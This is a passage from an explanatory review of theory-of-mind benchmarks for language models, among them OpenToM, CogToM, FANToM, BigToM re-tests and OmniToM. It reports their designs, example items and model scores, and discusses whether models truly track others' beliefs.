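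In one of them, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. They both notice a rubber duck in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to spare Sam the sight of it, so she puts it in her own backpack. Sam sees her do it, but she doesn't know that. The questions come in three kinds:

- *Location* questions can be coarse (does Sam think the duck is still where it was at first?) or fine (where exactly does he think it is?). A second-order version asks what Amy thinks that Sam thinks. Sam knows that the duck has moved, while Amy believes that he doesn't.
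- *Multi-hop* questions add a further step. From Sam's point of view, has the duck become easier or harder to get? It is now harder, because people don't normally take things out of someone else's backpack. Others ask whether a container has become fuller.
- *Attitude* questions ask whether the observer would feel positive, neutral or negative about the move, assuming that he saw it. Sam saw Amy take a duck that he loves and doesn't know why, so the answer is negative.

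The program randomly gives some movers a wrong idea of what the observer likes. Otherwise, a model could answer the attitude question without working out what Sam knows, by choosing "positive" whenever the story calls the mover considerate and "negative" whenever it doesn't. Because of these mistakes, Amy upsets Sam despite meaning well, and a spiteful mover who shows off the duck because she thinks Sam hates it might please him by accident.

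Xu and colleagues write the intended reasoning as a formula, given here with slightly different symbols:

$$\mathrm{att}^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\mathrm{att}}\;P\big(\mathrm{att}\mid do(\mathrm{act}),\,\mathrm{pref}_{\mathrm{obs}}\big)$$

The right answer, *att\**, is the most probable attitude given the mover's action, *act*, and the observer's own preference, *pref_obs*. The *do* notation treats the action as a given, whatever motive led to it. The mover's personality and intention do not appear because the observer can't see them. This is a simplification, since Sam might know from experience that Amy is kind and give her the benefit of the doubt.

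### Better at locations than at feelings

Some answers in OpenToM are more common than others, so Xu and colleagues report macro-averaged F1. They compute an F1 score for each possible answer, which combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it is correct. They then average these scores so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. A perfect score is 1. The human column shows how closely three annotators agreed with one another, and "fine-tuned" refers to a small Llama 2 model that the researchers trained on OpenToM.

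| Question | Human | Random guess | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, chain of thought | Fine-tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | .990 | .491 | .643 | .942 | .978 |
| Coarse location, second-order | .993 | .467 | .442 | .828 | .749 |
| Multi-hop, first-order | .855 | .345 | .658 | .835 | .936 |
| Multi-hop, second-order | .770 | .323 | .637 | .755 | .784 |
| Attitude | .862 | .328 | .544 | .580 | .547 |

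Written reasoning brought models close to human scores on first-order coarse locations and multi-hop questions, but barely helped with attitudes. Fine-tuning also helped less with attitudes. The small model scored .978 on coarse location but .547 on attitude, about what GPT-4-Turbo scored without any training on the benchmark. Part of the difference may be because each story has only one attitude question. The researchers repeated these questions many times in the training data to give them more weight, but the model still had fewer different examples to learn from.

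The attitude errors suggest that models relied on the shortcut OpenToM was meant to block. The mover was considerate in every story where GPT-4-Turbo answered "positive" but the observer should feel neutral, and inconsiderate or negativistic in every story where it answered "negative" but the observer should feel positive.

A third pattern, linking GPT-4-Turbo's errors to the mover's personality, is weaker than it looks. When the model mistook a neutral attitude for a negative one, the mover had one of the two unpleasant personalities 79.6% of the time. But there are only three personalities, so if they are equally common, about 67% of these errors would involve an unpleasant mover by chance.

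Xu and colleagues also tried asking the model which events a character knew about before asking the test question. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's first-order coarse location score to .838 but lowered its attitude score to .488. Identifying what Sam saw is apparently not enough to predict Sam's attitude. The model must also ignore what the story reveals about Amy's kindness and judge her action by what Sam wants.

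### Seeing and knowing in newer models

Newer models have improved on many of these tasks, though unevenly. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) built *CogToM* from adapted developmental psychology tests and some of their own, with 46 task types and 8,513 items in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. Early ones such as Llama 2 scored around 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. On task types that earlier benchmarks covered, average scores for individual questions cluster between 90% and 100%, which makes strong models hard to tell apart.

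Most models did well on emotions, desires and non-literal language, with scores between 80% and 95%. They did worst on questions about what another person perceives, where the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options. Human annotators agreed with one another on all the perception questions. Second-order false beliefs also remained harder for the models than first-order ones.

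GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests the link between perceiving something and knowing it. Children usually master the See-Know Task first. Ullman's transparent bag also depends on this link. BigToM states what each character perceives, which makes its results easier to interpret but leaves out an inference that GPT-5.1 still often got wrong.

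Tong and colleagues think that models imitate theory of mind from patterns in text and lack the grounding in perception that children have. The scores are compatible with this, but some of the perception results may reflect trouble with spatial reasoning. In one task, the model has to imagine a scene from another person's position. GPT-5.1 couldn't write acceptable new items for this task, so the researchers made them by swapping different objects into five examples. A model that can't handle those five layouts will fail many nearly identical items.

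The high emotion scores also need careful interpretation, because a story's wording can give away the answer to a question about feelings. OpenToM's attitude questions were designed to avoid this. GPT-5.1 had also drafted most of CogToM's items before taking the test, although people checked the items and Qwen3-235B did about as well or better. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning had helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal with OpenToM's coarse location questions, so GPT-5.1 might do considerably better on the See-Know Task if it could reason first.

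## FANToM: asking about one piece of information in several ways

A model can answer one question about a character correctly, then contradict that answer when asked another. Kim and colleagues built FANToM to expose such contradictions. They ask six types of question about who knows a given fact, and a model gets full credit only if all its answers are right. They also used conversations instead of stories because they thought stories reveal too much.

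### Conversations that somebody misses

A narrator may state what the reader is supposed to infer. Kim and colleagues give the example of a story that says Carlos did not see what happened and so doesn't know where the apple is. A model can answer a question about what Carlos knows by copying that sentence. People in conversation seldom say who knows what, so the model has to infer it from who was present when someone shared the information.

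FANToM contains 256 small-talk conversations between people who have just met, on topics such as pets or retirement. Each conversation begins with two or three people. Then someone leaves, giving one of 64 reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, and the others move on to a new subtopic. Whoever joins or rejoins later has missed what the others said in the meantime. This information asymmetry is how FANToM meets Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging criterion.

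A version of GPT-3 wrote the conversations. GPT-4 then listed what the absent person had missed and turned it into questions. A marker in the text showed GPT-4 where that person had joined, but models taking the test don't get this marker. Human checkers read every conversation, and the researchers removed the question sets that the checkers marked as wrong, roughly 8.6% of the total.

Each conversation comes in two lengths. The short version covers only the part around one person's absence. It averages 13.8 turns of about 22 words each, which still makes it far longer than a ToMi story. The full version averages 24.5 turns.

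### Six questions about Linda's dog

Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again. The underlying fact question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and the six types of question built on it are these:

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know. |
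| Belief, choice | The same, with two options: she believes it is a golden retriever, or she doesn't know the breed | She doesn't know the breed. |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? (repeated for each person) | Yes for all but Kailey |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
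| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? (repeated for each person) | Yes for all but Kailey |

For the answerability questions, the model must first find the breed in the conversation. The access questions state the breed, so the model only has to work out who heard it.

Kim and colleagues made the wrong answers to belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. "Golden retriever" appears in the text, so a model that matches words will pick it. Sometimes the right answer is a specific belief rather than ignorance. In another conversation, Gina is away when Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that upbeat songs motivate her. The official answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs, though a careful reader might reply that Gina doesn't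 know.

To score free answers, a program converts the model's answer and the two options into embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. The answer counts as correct if it is closer to the right option. Nonsense, such as a repeated name, can also be closer to the right option, so the researchers report word overlap as well.

In the belief questions, the right option is always the view of the person who was away. A system that always chose the less informed view would do well on them, but it would fail the list questions, where the answer must name exactly the people who know the information. Kim and colleagues use the term *illusory theory of mind* when a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. Their main score gives credit only when a model answers every question in a set correctly. One version of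 the score covers all six question types, and another leaves out the free-response question so that they can compare models with people.

### Results in 2023

Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets, each set going to one person, and got 28 completely right (87.5%). With so few sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also answered only the choice question and the two lists, because the yes/no questions would have repeated what the lists had already asked. These are the scores on short conversations, in per cent:

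| | Whole set, no free answer | Whole set, all six types | Belief, choice | Answerability, list | Access, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5 | – | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 12.3 | 8.2 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 (June), chain of thought | 26.6 | 18.4 | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 (October), chain of thought | 14.8 | 6.8 | 74.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.7 | 26.5 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 |

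Both GPT-4 runs used the version labelled 0613, yet the score with chain of thought nearly halved between June and October. The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model from Google, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. It did about as well as people on the choice question but far worse on whole sets. Longer texts made the task harder, and GPT-4's June score with chain of thought fell from 26.6% to 15.4% on full conversations.

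Kim and colleagues point out that models did better on the choice question than on the lists, even though saying what Kailey believes requires knowing who heard the information. Part of this gap comes from the question formats. Guessing gets half of the choice questions right, while a list requires a correct judgment about each person, and a set involves nearly four people on average. In June, GPT-4 with chain of thought scored about 89% on the yes/no answerability questions. If it judged each person correctly that often and its errors were independent, it would be right about everyone in about 63% of sets, which is not far above its actual list score of 51.1%.

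Comparing the answers about one person at a time avoids this problem. GPT-4's answers about each person agreed across the answerability and access questions 73.4% of the time. For about a quarter of the people, it contradicted itself, for example by putting someone on one list but not the other.

The fine-tuned model's errors look different, because it seems to have got some situations entirely wrong instead of giving contradictory answers about them. It got all the access questions right in 54.4% of sets and the whole set right in 53.7%. So when it correctly identified who had heard the information, it almost always got the rest right too, apart from the free answer.

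Without chain of thought, models more often listed people who had missed the information than left out people who had heard it. With chain of thought, they wrongly included people less often, but most models wrongly left people out more often. On the yes/no questions, it mainly reduced wrong "yes" answers. Written reasoning apparently made models more likely to conclude that somebody doesn't know.

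### The re-test of 2025

Two years later, *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on three of the benchmarks. Some were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The paper used 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi (the reworded version of ToMi), 249 items from BigToM, and 1,086 questions about 64 short FANToM conversations.

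The BigToM sample was so small because many items turned out to be faulty or debatable. The researchers took 100 items from each of six conditions, the true-belief and false-belief versions of the forward belief, forward action and backward belief questions. They had 510 people answer these items, about 13 people per item, and kept an item only if more than 90% agreed. This removed 351 of the 600 items. Average agreement ranged from 94% on forward belief questions with a false belief to 68% on backward belief questions with a true one.

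The discarded items that the researchers inspected often had incoherent stories or debatable answers, though not all the discarded items were wrong. Agreement was only 69% on forward action questions with a false belief, so some of GPT-4's errors on those questions in 2023 may have been reasonable answers. The filter made the test fairer but also easier, because it removed the items that people found hard.

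| Model | BigToM, corrected | FANToM, whole sets | ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | ParaphrasedToMi, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 98.0 | 40.7 | 76.0 | 58.0 |
| o1-preview | 98.3 | 44.4 | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o1, high effort | 98.8 | 37.9 | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.2 | 1.9 | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
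| QwQ 32B preview | 93.6 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 90.0 |

All but the first two rows are reasoning models. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview differ by only about one item on the corrected BigToM but are far apart on FANToM. Their FANToM percentages are consistent with a total of 54 scored sets, of which GPT-4o would have got 6 right and o1-preview 24. GPT-4o with chain of thought would have got 22, only two fewer than o1-preview.

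In the true-belief column, o1-preview got only 36% right, worse than guessing, although these questions are supposed to be easier. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning, and suggest studying how reinforcement learning affects the trade-off between the two kinds of belief. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause, though, because when the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its false-belief score rose by 37.5 points and its true-belief score fell by 22.5. Three other ordinary models also gained on false beliefs and lost on true ones. In 2023, written reasoning had shifted answers on FANToM in the same direction. ParaphrasedToMi's vaguer verbs may add to the problem, because they make it easier for a model to infer, while reasoning, that someone might have missed an event.

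More reasoning did not reliably help. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%, but the smaller o3-mini's fell from 65.5% to 28.5%.

A procedure called thought-tracing did help. For each step of a text, a model notes what one character perceived, proposes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts and weights them by how well they explain what the character does next. GPT-4o got 54.7% of FANToM sets right with thought-tracing and chain of thought, and 41.5% with thought-tracing alone. The perception step mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the 41.5% score by 17 points, while leaving out the weighting did not lower it.

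These figures date from February 2025, and the newest models in the table from January of that year. Later scores cover only parts of FANToM. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report up to 97.53% on 324 of its belief questions, 99.50% on BigToM and 100% on Hi-ToM, the last with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. Their method, RecToM, gives the models considerable help. To find out what Ana thinks Ben thinks, it first works out the story as Ana saw it, then which parts of that version Ben saw. The model judges what each person could observe, using rules supplied for each benchmark, and a fixed procedure updates part of the record. The results show that recent models can do the individual steps, but not how often the same models would get a whole FANToM set right unaided.

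### Illusory or unreliable?

Kim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that theory of mind had not yet emerged in language models "in any manner" and that models relied mainly on word correlations. On this reading, a model's wrong answers about Kailey show that its right answers did not come from understanding either.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, think that the models have much of the theory-of-mind ability but use it unreliably, and that reasoning training makes them more reliable without giving them a new ability. They wrote 14 tasks based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to several models, including Anthropic's Claude with reasoning switched on and off. Claude scored 71% of the points with reasoning and 50% without.

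In one of these tasks, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box himself. The model seems to have had an ability that it failed to use the first time, but the follow-up question may also have suggested to it that something was wrong.

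Other results from the same tests fit this interpretation less well. In four of the 14 tasks, the object is in a transparent container or on top of something, so a returning character would see it at once. Claude (with or without reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini got none of these right. GPT-5 earned half the points on two of them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these tasks requires picturing the scene, which would mean the models lack something the tasks require.

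They also cite the re-test, where the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is most noticeable on FANToM, the benchmark where inconsistency lowers scores the most. But their comparison leaves out GPT-4o with chain of thought, which beat o1 at every effort setting, so writing out the reasoning may account for most of the gain, with or without special training. The training also didn't make every model consistent, since o3-mini scored 1.9% and QwQ scored zero. The ParaphrasedToMi results are a problem for this view too. An unreliable model should make mistakes on both kinds of question, but o1-preview got every false-belief question right and nearly two thirds of the true-belief questions wrong. This bias towards one answer makes its perfect false-belief score illusory in much the sense that Kim and colleagues meant.

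Their stronger claim, that the ability is entirely absent, is also hard to reconcile with the results. Guessing would not get 24 of 54 sets right, since each set contains two lists and several yes/no questions. A shortcut could still explain some of these successes. The rule "whoever has just joined doesn't know, and everyone else does" would probably give the right answers for many short conversations. Le and colleagues tested a program of this kind on ToMi, but Kim and colleagues did not do so for FANToM.

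Repeated attempts could help distinguish the two readings. De Haan and colleagues propose comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and giving credit if any of several attempts succeeds. If the original model eventually finds the same answers, training has mainly made it more reliable. Whole sets of questions would suit this test better than single two-option questions, which a model would soon pass by guessing.

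### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, a paper whose subtitle calls theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken", Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object to the whole question-and-answer format. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. We expect a person who can predict a partner's next move to use that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the failure to use it the knowing-doing gap.

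In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win adds one point, a tie adds none, and a loss subtracts one. The score is regret, which is how many points per round a player falls short of the best possible play. Random play has a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round |
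|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move but played hardly better than at random. The smaller model in the last row, which was trained to imitate R1's reasoning, played very well but predicted poorly. However, its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner who responded to the model's moves by changing their own.

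The experiment clearly separates predicting from acting, but it involves little theory of mind, because nobody in it has a false belief or lacks information. When the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, it still did worse than the simple program. It no longer had to predict anything, so it evidently had trouble choosing the winning reply or handling a long prompt.

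A game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what FANToM tests. Two copies of a model, each assigned a profession, see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a fisherman, and the words are "oven", "net", "salt" and "house". If both know each other's profession, "salt" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should pick "net", since the fisherman doesn't know the other player is a baker. If neither knows, both should ignore their own profession and pick "house".

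Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model in the test, coordinated as expected in nearly all games of the first two kinds. It struggled with the third kind unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models coordinated in only about 20–30% of games of the second kind and fewer of the third, where they usually failed because at least one player picked the word for its own profession. There were only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. Still, the other models made the mistake that FANToM tests for, treating something they knew as if their partner knew it too.

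### The beliefs behind an answer

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *OmniToM*: a right answer reveals too little about how the model understood the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also conclude that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think she still believes it is in the box. The mistake goes unnoticed unless someone asks what Bob thinks Alice believes.

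OmniToM therefore requires a model to write down the facts of a story and the relevant beliefs of everyone in it. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 reference statements. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an F1 of 61.63 out of 100 for matching the reference statements, but it answered 80.67% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions, so the two tasks evidently measure different things.

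The F1 score is hard to interpret by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements and GPT-5 judged the matches, and replacing GPT-5 with another judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. A model may also leave out a belief because it seems too obvious to mention. The individual errors are better evidence. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent. FANToM's access questions would catch that error, but no fixed set of questions can cover every belief a model might get wrong.
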